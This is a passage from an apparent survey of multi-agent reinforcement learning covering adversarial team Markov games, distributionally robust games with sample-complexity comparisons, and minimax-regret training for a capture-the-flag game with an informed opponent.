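IPGmax requires the rewards and the probability of each next state to be known. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed this requirement with an algorithm called ISPNG, in which each player sees only the state and their own reward. The opponent first trains against the team's fixed policies, and then all the teammates adjust theirs. The players have to take turns, but they need no other communication.

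ISPNG also replaces the linear program with a small penalty on the opponent during training. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares of how often the opponent takes each action in each state, so it favours spreading play evenly. When Cara and Dan flip fair coins, all of Otto's choices earn the same, and the penalty leads him to mix them equally. This mix is his only best response, and it already forms the equilibrium with the team's strategy. The penalty also makes his response change gradually as the team's policies change, so the learning process can be proved to converge.

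The number of samples is again polynomial in the sum of the action counts. But the bound requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, and it grows as the probability of the least likely one shrinks. The result is still an approximate Nash equilibrium, whose value may be far below that of the TME.

### When the real environment differs from the simulator

Agents often train in a simulator whose probabilities are slightly wrong. In a robust Markov game, each player evaluates a plan by its worst result over all environments close to the simulated one. A plan is a robust CCE if no player can improve their own worst-case result by abandoning it.

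*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removed the product of action counts from the bound for a standard version of this problem. In this version, up to a share ρ of the probability may move to different next states after any joint action.

Because agents plan for the worst case, they can't simply average over what their teammates do. Suppose one next state is worth 0, another is worth 1, and ρ is 1/2, so a probability of up to 1/2 can move to the bad state. Dan is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one leading to each state. In the worst case, the action leading to the bad state is worth 0 and the other is worth 1/2, for an average of 1/4. If Cara instead averaged the probabilities first, she would start with an even chance of each state. Moving a probability of 1/2 would then make the bad state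 certain, for a value of 0.

A single simulated next state cannot give an unbiased estimate of these worst cases. Wang's algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step and learns each state's plan through repeated rounds:

1. Each player draws an action from their current probabilities.
2. The simulator produces a batch of possible next states for that joint action.
3. Each player uses the whole batch to estimate their own worst case.
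4. Each player's bandit algorithm uses that estimate to update the probability of the action the player took.

All the players share one batch, and its average error does not depend on the number of states. Each time play reaches a given state, the final plan picks one round at random, and the players draw actions from their probabilities from that round.

The algorithm needs about SAH⁵D⁴/ε⁴ samples, where A is the largest number of actions any player has and D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. An earlier algorithm by Shi and colleagues needed about SH³D/ε² times the number of joint actions. The table uses ten steps, ten states, ten actions per player, ρ = 1/2 and an error of 0.1, and again leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

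| Players | Earlier bound, samples | Wang's bound, samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^12 |

The new bound is better only for larger teams, and making the error ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times under the earlier bound. Wang also assumes that the rewards are known and that the simulator can start from any state with any joint action, so the players never have to reach rare states through their own actions.

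### Too many states to list

A bound proportional to the number of states is useless if there are infinitely many states. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, instead describe each combination of a state and an agent's own action with d known numbers, called features. They assume that the expected reward and next-state probabilities, averaged over the other agents' actions, are linear in these features. Their algorithm needs about H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples from a simulator, regardless of the number of states or joint actions.

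The benefit depends on finding a few good features. A game with ten states and ten actions per agent can always be described with 100 features, but the bound for 100 features, ten steps and an error of 0.1 is 10^19 samples.

Gai and Shi also define the worst case differently from Wang. Each agent first averages over the others' actions and then considers errors around that average, so the example with Dan's two actions is worth 0 instead of 1/4. This definition makes it easier to avoid the product of action counts, but the resulting plan protects against a different set of errors.

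The paper also gives a method for agents that learn by playing full episodes instead of using a simulator. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but the agents must be able to gather experience in altered versions of the environment as well as the original one.

### An opponent that knows more

In the earlier games in this section, both sides see the same state. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a capture-the-flag game in which the Blue team must find a flag hidden in one of several places, while the Red team knows where it is. Blue could train for the odds it expects, such as a 60% chance that the flag is on the right and a 40% chance that it is on the left, but Red could exploit this by changing how often it uses each place.

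Preparing only for the worst place can be too cautious. Suppose Blue could win 90% of games if it knew the flag was on the left, and 40% if it knew the flag was on the right.

| Plan | Wins if left | Wins if right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 40% | 40 points |
| Balanced | 75% | 30% | 15 points |

The cautious plan has the better worst result, but it gives up a large gain when the flag is on the left. Aggarwal and How minimise the largest regret, which is the difference between what Blue achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the flag's location. They consider only locations that are reasonably likely, assuming that rare locations will remain rare.

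Like Team-PSRO in the poker section, the algorithm builds up lists of team policies through reinforcement learning, but it uses regret to decide how to mix them. In one test game, three Blue agents have 16 steps to pass through a narrow zone and find a flag at the end of one of three corridors, while two Red agents defend it. Across the experiments, the algorithm gave Blue substantially better worst-case results over the possible locations than training for the expected chances of each location.

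The theory assumes that averaging two Blue strategies never gives a worse result than the average of their results. This holds if the teammates share randomness, because they can randomly pick the same one of the two strategies, but it can fail if they randomise separately, as with the mismatched coins in matching pennies.
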